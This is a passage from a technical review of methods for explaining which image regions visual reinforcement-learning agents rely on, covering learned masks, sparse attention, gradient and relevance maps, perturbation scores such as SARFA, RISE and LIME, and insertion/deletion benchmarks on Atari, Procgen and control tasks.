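At a mask value of 0.1, the result is 0.1x + 0.9ε, and multiplying it by ten gives x + 9ε, where the noise is too strong for the pixel to be readable. Large uniform areas remain partly readable, because averaging over 81 similar pixels cuts the noise from 9 to 1. The last term of the loss adds up all the mask values, so every visible pixel increases the loss. MaDi's loss has no such term. The mask hides everything if λ is too high and nothing if it is too low, so the size of the visible area partly reflects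 the value the researcher chooses.

Most of the experiments used fixed recordings of a simulated running cheetah with videos in the background. A network learned to infer the agent's action from an earlier and a later frame, and a policy then learned to imitate the recorded actions using that network's features. The researchers tested the policy on a clean background. With recordings of an expert, the average return over three levels of distraction was 24.7 without masks, 10.8 with random masks and 106.0 with learned masks. When they trained the mask with Q-learning instead, the average rose from 12.9 to 40.2, but at the hardest level it rose only from 3.4 to 5.3.

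The version that scored 106.0 doesn't use its mask when it acts. Tomar and colleagues trained its encoder on both masked and unmasked frames, so it could then work without the masking network. A version that trained only on masked frames and kept the mask scored 49.4. Another version, trained with masks occasionally swapped between images, scored 78.1. The mask helped shape the 106.0 policy, but that policy receives the whole image, so a picture of the mask doesn't show which parts it uses.

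They also reversed the goal and trained a mask to hide as little as possible while making the task fail. An encoder trained on the pixels this mask hid scored 96.8, close to the original method. The two goals can still produce different maps, neither of them wrong, because they define importance differently. In the earlier road-sign example, either the arrow or the distance was enough to choose the right turn. A mask that keeps as little as possible could show only the arrow, but one that makes the choice impossible has to hide both.

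Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that agents using their masks still perform worse than agents trained without distractors. They suspect that information leaks around the edges of the visible area and that the encoder performs poorly when masks differ slightly between training and testing.

### What has overtaken these methods

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, dropped the mask and split the agent's features instead. Their agent, T2RD, compresses each image into 100 numbers that should matter for the task (c) and 100 that should not (u). The policy receives only c. A prime marks features of an altered copy of the image, and the loss is

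$$L=\lVert c'_t-c_t\rVert^2+100\,\lVert z_t-d(c'_t,u_t)\rVert^2+0.1\,\lVert p(c'_t,a_t)-c_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

The first term makes c the same for the original and the altered image. In the second, a decoder d must rebuild the original's full features z from the altered image's c and the original's u, which fails if c contains traces of the alteration. In the last, a predictor p must predict the next c from the current c and the action a.

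Wang and colleagues added the prediction term because c might otherwise retain things the task doesn't need, such as the agent's shadow. A shadow is a poor example, since it moves with the body and is easy to predict from the actions. They also note that the split may fail where appearance matters, such as when a robot must recognise terrain by its texture.

The published scores on video hard have not improved steadily. Each column below comes from that method's own paper, so differences in training may explain some of the gaps.

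| Task | SGQN, 2022 | MaDi, 2023 | T2RD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 739 | 504 | 444 |
| Walker, standing | 851 | 920 | 895 |
| Ball in cup | 782 | 758 | 616 |
| Cartpole, swinging up | 544 | 619 | 725 |
| Finger, spinning | 822 | 358 | 833 |
| Average | 748 | 632 | 703 |

T2RD beats SGQN in three of the five tasks, but the oldest method has the highest average. T2RD's advantage over SGQN is clearer when the colours of the body and the scene change, with averages of 924 and 845 respectively, based on the scores Wang and colleagues report.

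Part of T2RD's improvement comes from its altered training images, which include both blends with photographs and images passed through a random filter. SGQN used only blends. When trained only on blends, T2RD scored 464 in finger spinning and 519 in cartpole on video hard, both below SGQN. When Wang and colleagues trained SGQN on both kinds, it scored 746 and 596, below T2RD with the same images. Which method scores higher on these tasks therefore depends on the training images. Unlike a mask, T2RD's 100 numbers have no positions in the image, so they cannot serve as a map of importance.

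### Masks computed from unfamiliar images

Horsch and colleagues raise an objection to pixel masks in general. A masked policy has the form π(M(s) ⊙ s), where M is an ordinary network. Researchers add a mask because ordinary networks often fail on unfamiliar images, but M has to process those same images first. If M fails, it may hide the enemy and leave the scenery visible.

They write that M depends on the entire image, so a change anywhere in the image could change the mask. This claim is too strong for MaDi, whose three convolutional layers with ordinary-sized filters give each mask value a small receptive field, so a change in one corner can't affect the mask in another. The claim applies better to InfoGating, whose larger network combines information from across the frame. But even a local mask can fail on textures absent from its training. Echchahed and Castro also list poor generalisation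 in new settings or under heavy distraction as a limitation of attention methods.

Horsch and colleagues support the objection with attention maps from Dodgeball, a Procgen game in which the agent must avoid walls, enemies and the balls they throw. On a training level, an agent with a pixel mask attended mostly to its own surroundings. On a new level, it also attended to areas with no apparent meaning. These maps show single frames, and they show the attention of the layers after the mask, which could have failed even if the mask worked. The control tasks would allow a more direct test, because a simulator can draw the same pose with and without a background video. If applying the mask computed from the plain frame to the frame with the video restored the score, the original mask would have been the cause of the failure.

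### Counting paths through the layers

Their own agent masks the connections between tokens, the feature vectors that its attention layers process. A convolutional network turns the frame into tokens and adds positions. In each attention layer, the agent then decides at random whether token i may read token j:

$$M_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\bigl(\sigma(\tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j+\beta)\bigr).$$

The sigmoid σ turns the score into a probability, and the draw gives 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The queries and keys marked with a tilde are used only for the mask; the layer has separate ones for its attention weights. β sets how many links are open at the start of training. The softmax divides the attention among the open links only, so a closed link gets a weight of exactly zero. Training uses the Gumbel-softmax with a straight-through estimator.

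In the first layer, each decision depends on only two tokens, so unfamiliar scenery elsewhere can't affect it. In later layers, a token may already contain information from many others, or from only a few if the earlier layers have few open links.

Information can also travel through intermediate tokens. Take three tokens and two layers. In the first layer, token 2 reads token 1, and in the second, token 3 reads token 2. No mask has a link from token 1 to token 3, but information from token 1 reaches token 3 through token 2. Matrix multiplication finds such routes. In each matrix below, a one in row i and column j means that token i receives information from token j. The ones on the diagonal are the shortcuts that carry every token past the layer unchanged. The second layer comes first in the product:

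$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry in row 3, column 1 is one, the number of paths from token 1 to token 3. Swapping the two layers makes this entry zero, because token 3 then receives information from token 2 before token 2 has received any from token 1.

The count comes from Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, who used it in a network that predicts how objects in a scene will move. Horsch and colleagues added a final step that collects the tokens into one vector for the policy and has a mask of its own. If it reads only token 3, the policy's output has three incoming paths, one from each token. With every link open there would be 3 × 4² = 48. A further loss sets the share of paths that stay open:

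$$L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha-\frac{\text{open paths}}{\text{possible paths}}\right)^2\right].$$

In the main experiments α is 0.05. The loss penalises too few paths as well as too many, and it pushes every frame towards the same share, whether the agent needs only its immediate surroundings or half the maze. Links the policy doesn't need may stay open to meet the target, much as status-panel patches may have filled the spare places in Tang and colleagues' top ten. Lei and colleagues set no share in advance. Their training removes paths as long as the prediction error is no higher than that of a network with all links open.

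Even a small share of open paths can connect every input to the output. In the example, only 3 of 48 paths are open, about 6 per cent, yet all three tokens are connected to the output. With 64 tokens and two layers, there are 64 × 65² = 270,400 possible paths. Five per cent of them is 13,520, and 64 are enough to connect every token. The loss discourages the agent from reading everything, but doesn't force it to drop any input.

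The count of open paths shows which tokens can reach the action, but it indicates little about how much they influence it. A path with an attention weight of 0.001 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.9. Even a token with no open path can affect the action, because its key helps determine whether other tokens read it, so changing the token could open a closed link.

### Results in ten Procgen games

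Horsch and colleagues trained four kinds of agent with PPO on 200 levels of each game and tested them on 100 others. The scores are averages over ten runs on the test levels. The agents in the last three columns use attention.

| Game | Convolutional network | No mask | Pixel mask | Sparse links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 |
| Fruitbot | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 |
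| Coinrun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 |
| Starpilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 |
| Climber | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 |

The agent with sparse links has the highest score in nine games. In Coinrun, the plain convolutional network does just as well. In Starpilot and Chaser, the plain network also beats the other two attention agents, so the sparse agent leads them partly because ordinary attention learned these games badly.

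The pixel mask raised the attention agent's score in four games and lowered it in six, but most of the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. These results are weak evidence for the objection to pixel masks. The test may also be unfair, because Grooten and colleagues had found that their mask adds almost nothing without blended images, and Horsch and colleagues appear to have trained their mask without such images.

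In Dodgeball, the sparse agent scored 13.24 on the levels it had trained on, while the agent with no mask scored 5.33. The sparse agent's lead was thus 7.9 points on training levels, compared with 7.1 on new ones. This suggests that sparse links helped the agent learn the game, besides any help in transferring what it had learned.

In Maze, the sparse agent scored 9.77 on the training levels, close to the maximum of 10, but only 5.41 on new ones. The small benefit fits their view that mazes contain little to ignore. The gap between the two scores also suggests memorisation, since an agent that reads few tokens can still rely on a spurious cue.

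They also varied α. In Dodgeball every level of sparsity they tried improved the test score, and in Maze none helped much. The agent performed well over a wide range of settings, which is convenient in practice but makes the score a poor guide to the right number of inputs. The sparse agent's attention maps look sensible, with most of the attention around or in front of the agent. Horsch and colleagues show the maps but don't alter the highlighted areas to check whether the action changes.

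### A mask inside a world model

TaskSense, Islam and Huber's agent, applies a mask to the image before the encoder of a world model, and the model has to reconstruct only the masked image. The mask could end up hiding everything, because a black image would be the easiest to reconstruct and the penalty on large masks also favours hiding more of the image. The action-prediction term counters this by penalising the squared error in predicting the agent's last action from the change between two masked frames. The agent samples each patch's mask value separately, so the values don't have to add up to a fixed total as they do under a softmax.

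The agent outperformed DreamerV3 only with distractors, and almost all of its lead came from three of the six tasks. It scored 531 to DreamerV3's 286 in Walker Run, 894 to 738 in Walker Walk and 402 to 267 in Cheetah Run. Both agents scored below 2 in Hopper Hop. The distractors were harsher than ordinary video because the background switched to an unrelated photograph at every step. Oddly, the agent did better in Walker Run with these photographs (531) than without them (474), so the scores probably vary a good deal between runs.

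Islam and Huber removed or replaced parts of the method in two tasks. Without the action-prediction term, the score dropped and the attention spread over the image. The score also dropped markedly when they replaced the random mask with a fixed one computed from the same probabilities. They explain that random masks expose the model to many partial views during training. If so, part of the benefit comes from practice with incomplete images, which a picture of the mask doesn't show.

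The action-prediction term also affects how to interpret the mask. When a robot arm reaches for a target, the arm's movement reveals the last action, but the target reveals little about it. A mask trained this way could favour the arm, although the next action also depends on the target. Islam and Huber acknowledge that cues for predicting actions may differ from those that matter for long-term reward.

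### Does better generalisation make a mask correct?

Researchers often present higher scores and plausible masks together, as if each confirmed the other. This is reasonable only for the parts of the image that the test changes. If an agent keeps its score when the background changes, it can't depend much on the old background, and a mask that hides the background is consistent with that. The test doesn't show which parts of the foreground the agent uses, or how they rank in importance.

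Lei and colleagues could check their masks directly, because a simulator records which objects affect which. They compared their sparse network with an ordinary transformer in a version of Pong. The prediction errors were almost the same, 8.60 for the sparse network and 8.83 for the transformer. But the sparse network's map of causes differed from the true map by an average of 1.51 links, counting both missing and extra links, while the transformer's differed by 6.37. The researchers got the transformer's figure by choosing the cut-off for its attention weights that best fitted the true map, which they could do only because they already knew that map. The transformer's map included a link from the score display to the ball.

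Results were similar in a physics game with balls, ladders and cannons, with 1.17 wrong links against 6.29. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well even when one has a far less accurate map, so a good score alone doesn't show that a mask is accurate. The experiments also give some support to sparsity, since penalising paths made the maps more accurate. However, the networks were predicting the motion of objects that the researchers had already separated from the image. A policy has to find the objects in the pixels, and no simulator records what the policy depends on.

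When Lei and colleagues removed objects that had no effect on the one being predicted, the transformer's error in the physics game changed by 138 per cent on average, and the sparse network's changed much less. The transformer had depended on objects that were irrelevant to the task. A mask that hid those objects would have correctly identified what mattered in the game, but it would have concealed the transformer's dependence on them. That failure matters more for an importance score, which is supposed to describe the network.

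When a mask is trained together with the policy, their effects are hard to separate because the policy adapts to whatever the mask leaves visible. If the mask hides one of two equally useful cues from the start, the policy learns to use the other, and the mask accurately shows what that agent relies on. Another training run may produce an agent that uses the hidden cue instead and reaches the same score. Fitting the mask to a finished agent avoids this problem because the policy stays fixed while the mask is trained.

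## Saliency methods for agents already trained

Many trained agents have no attention layer or mask, and adding either would require retraining, which would produce a different agent. Saliency methods leave the network unchanged and compute an importance score for each part of the image. Some use gradients, some trace the output back through the layers, and others alter the image and measure how the output changes.

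### Gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient map scores each pixel by how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write it for a DQN agent as

$$Q(s,a)\approx w^{\top}s+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}.$$

Here s₀ is the current frame and w holds one score per pixel. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The method needs access to the network's weights, but it doesn't need a replacement value for hidden pixels.

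Gradients show how an agent responds to slight changes in brightness, but we often want to know about other changes, such as what a Pong agent does if the ball is missing or somewhere else. Dimming the ball by one per cent reveals little about that. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) add that following the gradient tends to produce images that could never occur in the game, and they found gradient maps hard to interpret. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the frame, which multiplies the computation by the number of copies.

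Grad-CAM, which Saulières found in several studies of agents, takes the gradient at a convolutional layer instead of at the pixels:

$$\beta_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial F^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\sum_k\beta_k F^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

F^k is the grid of outputs from filter k, and Z is the number of cells in that grid. Each filter's weight β is its average gradient, and the map L is the positive part of the weighted sum of the outputs. L takes the same amount of compute as a gradient map but has only as many cells as the layer, so it has the same location problems as attention maps.

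Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output value and divides it among the units of the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the pixels. In its basic form, a unit with activation a_i and connections w_ij to the layer above receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) chose this as their main method in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and it needs far fewer passes through the network than altering the image. It requires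 every weight and activation, and the researcher must choose a rule for each type of layer. Zero acts as an implicit replacement value, so under the basic rule a black pixel always gets zero relevance, even if the agent depends on that spot being empty.

The three-patch policy from earlier shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. Its output was 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4). The gradient measures how much the output would move if a patch's value changed, so with the attention weights held fixed, it equals those weights: 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Relevance propagation gives 0, 0.2 and −0.4, which are the amounts each patch's current value adds to the current output.

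### Blurring a spot or removing an object

Greydanus and colleagues alter the image and run the agent again. They blur one spot of the latest frame I at a time:

$$I'=I\odot(1-M_{ij})+A\odot M_{ij}.$$

A is a blurred copy of the frame, and M_ij is a soft round spot centred on pixel (i, j), so the frame changes only near that pixel. The scores for the actor and the critic are

$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\lVert u(I)-u(I')\rVert^2,\qquad S_V=\tfrac12\bigl(V(I)-V(I')\bigr)^2 ,$$

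where u stands for the logits, the numbers that enter the final softmax, and V is the value estimate. The two scores give separate maps of influence on the policy and on the value estimate. Scoring every pixel of an 80 by 80 frame would take 6,401 forward passes, counting one for the original frame. Greydanus and colleagues score every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 257. They need the agent's outputs but not its weights.

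They chose blurring because a grey square adds its own edges and colour, which the network may react to. But blurring an empty patch leaves it empty, so the score there is close to zero even if the agent is watching for a bullet to appear, as with the trip-wires that Mott and colleagues described.

In Pong, the agent trained by Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the saliency map highlighted its paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the agent had learned a fixed series of actions that exploits the game's predictability. But the agent has an LSTM and the blur affects only the latest frame, so it may already have known the ball's course from earlier frames. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and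 Jensen, 2019) found that explanations drawn from saliency maps are often unfalsifiable, but in this case, blurring the ball for many frames in a row could distinguish between the two explanations.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents given a known cue. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, then trained agents to predict that move. Control agents received random hints. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly differed in all three games and highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that used them. The method can therefore find a cue that dominates the policy, but the experiment does not test how well it ranks several weaker cues.

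Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects. They find the objects by matching small template images against the screen, paint one over with the background colour to get a new frame s_o, and compute

$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a).$$

A positive score means that the agent predicts more reward with the object present, and a negative score means that it predicts less. Iyer and colleagues report that the method takes 2k forward passes for k objects, but k + 1 would be enough because the original frame is the same each time. The method needs a template for every object and a background colour that makes the object disappear. The edited frame can also be implausible, as when Ms. Pac-Man, rather than one ghost, is removed from the maze.

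### Effects specific to the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) found in *Explain Your Move* that both methods highlight things that have little to do with the action being explained. In one of their chess positions, the best move is a bishop move that doesn't involve the white queen. Both methods still mark the queen as important, because removing it lowers the value of every move. Removing one of the black pawns raises the policy score of Greydanus and colleagues because it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

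Their own score, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how much the share P of the chosen action â falls:

$$\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a).$$

It then leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the rest and measures how much their shares change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score combines the two:

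$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

S is meant to be high only if the alteration lowers the chosen action's value relative to the others and leaves the other actions' values unchanged relative to each other. In the following example, the agent has three actions with Q-values 2, 1 and 0 and takes the first. The fourth column applies the formula of Greydanus and colleagues to the Q-values instead of the logits.

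| Object removed | Q-values afterwards | Q-difference (Iyer) | Half squared change (Greydanus) | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which helps every action | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, which helps only the chosen action | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C, which holds back the third action | 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The half squared change ranks B last, although B is the only object that specifically supports the chosen action. It also gives A a high score, although removing A subtracts the same amount from every logit and so leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The Q-difference gives A and B the same score. SARFA ranks B first and gives A a score of zero, but it barely lowers C's score, although removing C reverses the order of the other two actions. K has a strong effect only when D is large, which requires bigger gaps between the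 Q-values.

SARFA works with any way of altering the image, and the chosen alteration determines how many forward passes it needs and what values replace the original ones. Puri and colleagues blur Atari frames and remove chess pieces.

### Random masks, local models and Shapley values

Altering one spot at a time misses inputs that can stand in for each other, like the arrow and the distance on the road sign. Some methods borrowed from image classification hide many parts at once. RISE multiplies the frame by N random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible:

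$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

Here λ is a pixel, q is the chosen action's Q-value and p is the probability that a mask leaves a cell visible. LIME divides the frame into superpixels, which are regions of similar neighbouring pixels, and hides different combinations of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the agent's output from which regions are visible, and uses the model's coefficients as the regions' importance scores. Both methods replace hidden pixels with black and typically need a thousand or more forward passes per frame.

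The Shapley values described earlier also hide many inputs at once. If π_C(a|s) is the probability of action a when the agent has only the inputs in set C, then input i out of n scores

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[\pi_{C\cup\{i\}}(a|s)-\pi_C(a|s)\bigr],$$

where F is the full set of inputs. The scores add up to the difference between showing the agent everything and showing it nothing. For 49 image regions there are about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Researchers therefore sample random orders in which to reveal the inputs, and 100 orders of 49 regions take about 4,900 forward passes. As with the other methods, the result depends on how one fills in the hidden inputs.

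Saulières counts 13 studies that explain an agent's actions with SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values, and three that use LIME. The examples include traffic lights and power grids, where a state has few enough features to keep the computation manageable.

### Masks fitted to a frozen policy

All these methods start afresh with every frame. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a second network, SSINet, that learns to draw the map. They record 50,000 frames and actions from the finished agent, freeze its policy π and train a mask m with the loss

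$$L=\sum_i\tfrac12\lVert\pi(m(s_i)\odot s_i)-\pi(s_i)\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m(s_i)\rVert_1 .$$

The first term of SSINet's training loss penalises any change in the agent's output, and the second penalises visible pixels. After training, SSINet produces each new map in a single forward pass. It reuses the agent's own convolutional layers, so it needs full access to the network.

The replacement value is black, which caused a problem in Tennis, where something the agent needs is also black. Multiplying a black pixel by the mask leaves it black, so the mask cannot hide or reveal it. Shi and colleagues avoided this by adding a small constant to every pixel.

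They also trained masks with different values of α on a lane-following task. As α rose, the visible area shrank to the nearby lane markings and the inner edges of the lines, which they take to be the most important features. The penalty counts pixels, though, so it also favours small features over large ones.

The driving agent earned more reward with the mask than without it on nine of ten maps, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the mask filters out irrelevant information. That is useful, but a faithful explanation should reproduce the agent's mistakes as well as its successes. Because the masked agent drives better, its behavior doesn't quite match that of the agent the mask is supposed to explain.

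One comparison of saliency maps trained new policies on only the pixels that each kind of map let through. In Enduro, the new policies scored 2,755 with SSINet's masks, 1,741 with blur maps and 820 with gradient maps, and the order was the same in Seaquest and Space Invaders. The test shows which pixels are enough to learn the game, but the original agent may have used different ones.

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, extended the idea in VisionMask, which draws a separate mask for each action. It fills hidden areas with a reference value r and also builds the opposite image, in which only the supposedly unimportant pixels remain:

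$$s_m=s\odot m_a+r\odot(1-m_a),\qquad \tilde s_m=s\odot(1-m_a)+r\odot m_a .$$

Training adjusts the masks so that the frozen agent chooses action a from the first image and favors no action in the second. Further terms keep the masks small and smooth. The second image forces the mask to cover redundant cues together, such as the arrow and the distance on the road sign. Zuo and colleagues set r to a different constant in each game because the agents reacted strongly to black and to blurring.

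Unlike a jointly trained predictor, a frozen policy cannot learn to read a code in the mask. But neither loss prevents the mask network from producing outlines that happen to trigger the right action in the policy without showing what normally triggers it.

### How researchers test a map

Insertion and deletion tests check whether the highest-scoring pixels have the most influence on the agent's choice of action. A deletion test hides the pixels in order of importance and records the agent's confidence in its original action after each step. If the saliency map is faithful, confidence falls quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank image and reveals the pixels in the same order, so a faithful map gives a large area.

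The three-patch policy from earlier goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^output), and hiding a patch sets its value to zero. One ranking orders the patches by attention weight. The other orders them by how strongly each pushes the agent left, which puts the third patch first and the second patch last.

| Ranking | Probability of left as patches disappear | Average | Probability of left as patches appear | Average |
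|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attention weight | 0.55, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.50 |
| By push to the left | 0.45, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.58 |

The second ranking wins both tests, but on real images the two tests often disagree. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), a study of models that outline objects, found that insertion tends to favour broad maps and advises against ranking methods by insertion alone.

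*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten such measures into one mathematical framework and proves that a single set of scores can be the best under all ten. The proof assumes that summing the scores in each group of inputs ranks the groups by the effect of removing them. Redundant inputs can make this impossible. Suppose the road sign, where either the arrow or the distance is enough, also has a third cue with a moderate effect of its own. The third cue must score higher than the distance, because hiding it alone has more effect than hiding the distance alone. But it must also score lower than the distance, because hiding it together with the arrow has less effect than hiding the distance together with the arrow.

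Sanity checks, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers, test whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. The researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and draws a new map after each layer. A method fails if its map stays much the same. Some gradient and relevance-propagation methods fail on classifiers, and a method that passes may still produce inaccurate maps.

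### Five methods on four Atari games

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied both kinds of test to agents. They trained one DQN agent per game on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and used 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods: Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, SARFA, RISE, LIME and occlusion, which covers one small square at a time and measures how much the chosen action's Q-value falls.

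In the sanity checks, the blur maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct effect on the action. Huber and colleagues tried two changes to find out why. Painting the spots black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, rather than all actions, made the maps depend far more on the learned weights, which supports Puri and colleagues' objection. LIME's maps also looked suspiciously stable on one of three similarity measures, but probably only because the superpixels have the same borders whatever the network has learned.

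The insertion test revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the input. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it is too similar to how these methods make their maps. They measured the Q-value, divided by its value for the full image, to represent how good the agent considers the situation. They also measured the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state, to represent how much better the chosen action is. They ran each test with two kinds of blank image, one black and one filled with random noise.

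Every method has settings, such as the size of the square, and researchers often adjust these until the maps look right. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations and chose those with the best insertion scores that took no more than about three seconds per map. Testing each combination on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they used ten. They picked these ten after checking that 28 trial settings ranked in nearly the same order on them as on 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man states.

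The table gives the best method for each measure, with the score of a random map in brackets. It includes occlusion with grey squares and SARFA with blurring, two variants added after the main run.

| Game | State value, black | Advantage, black | State value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | Grey occlusion 2.98 (0.85) | Blurred SARFA 1.12 (−0.22) |
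| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | Grey occlusion 3.54 (0.88) | Blurred SARFA 0.73 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | Grey occlusion 0.07 (−1.10) | Grey occlusion 1.04 (0.89) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |

Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action, and occlusion or RISE for explaining the state value. The results on black images are good support for SARFA, which performed best in three of four games. For the state value on black images, occlusion performed best in only two games, and LIME did in the other two. The saliency maps also fit the distinction between action choice and state value. The other methods regularly highlighted the game score, which helps to predict value, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected did.

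The replacement value mattered at least as much as the method. In Ms. Pac-Man, black occlusion scored 3.08 on the state value when the test image was black, but 0.54 when it was noise, below the 0.85 of a random map. Grey occlusion scored 2.98 on noise and 0.32 on black. In the main run, before the two variants, random maps beat every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders when the test image was noise. A map that scores best when the test image is filled with the colour used for occlusion may only show how the agent reacts to that colour.

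The tests also put the agents in situations they had not been trained for. Some agents gave the blank image a higher value than the real one, so restoring the image lowered the value, whereas the insertion test assumes that it raises it. Huber and colleagues did not include gradients, relevance propagation or attention, so their ranking covers only methods that alter the image.

### Newer results on agents

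Zuo and colleagues later compared VisionMask with four of the same methods on PPO agents. The table gives the areas under the insertion curve (higher is better) and the deletion curve (lower is better), in that order.

| Game | VisionMask | RISE | LIME | Blur | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.38 / 0.19 | 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.20 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.56 |
| Enduro | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
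| Seaquest | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.08 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.46 / 0.26 | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

VisionMask had the best insertion score in every environment, but SARFA did slightly better on deletion in Enduro and Ms. Pac-Man. The paper's claim that VisionMask did best in every environment therefore does not hold for deletion. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA had the best deletion score and almost the worst insertion score on the same agent.

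The ranking of the older methods also conflicts with the earlier benchmark. RISE beats SARFA on insertion in all four games here, whereas in the earlier benchmark SARFA scored 1.70 and RISE 0.21 on the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man with a black image. The two studies used different agents, measured different outputs and tuned the methods differently. Zuo and colleagues used the public implementations, with LIME on its default settings, and the settings probably matter, given the search through 4,918 combinations.

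A second measure was how often the agent repeats its original action when it receives only the masked image. In Super Mario Bros. it did so 91 per cent of the time with VisionMask and 17 per cent with the blur maps. VisionMask has an advantage here because it trains on exactly this kind of image. The blur maps, which weren't designed to be used as masks, probably let too little of the image through. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the blur maps included almost all pixels, but that can't explain the 17 per cent, since an image with almost all its pixels would leave the action unchanged.

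Beylier and colleagues approached the disagreement between methods differently. They added up the relevance of all pixels in each object, averaged it over 50 fixed frames and tracked the result during training. Because the frames stayed the same, any shift had to come from the network and not from an object's size or colour. They studied four learning algorithms on Atari games, a custom version of Pong and simulated bodies with several senses, and repeated the main analyses with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps. They also altered the games to check whether differences in the maps accompanied differences in behaviour, because they believe the maps alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.

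### Compared with built-in attention

Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, lists 15 studies that produce saliency maps from attention, 10 that produce them by altering the image, and 7 that use gradients.

| Method | Cost per frame | Access needed | Replacement value | Unit scored | Specific to an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in attention | None beyond acting | Attention weights; agent must train with the layer | None | Grid cell or patch | Usually not |
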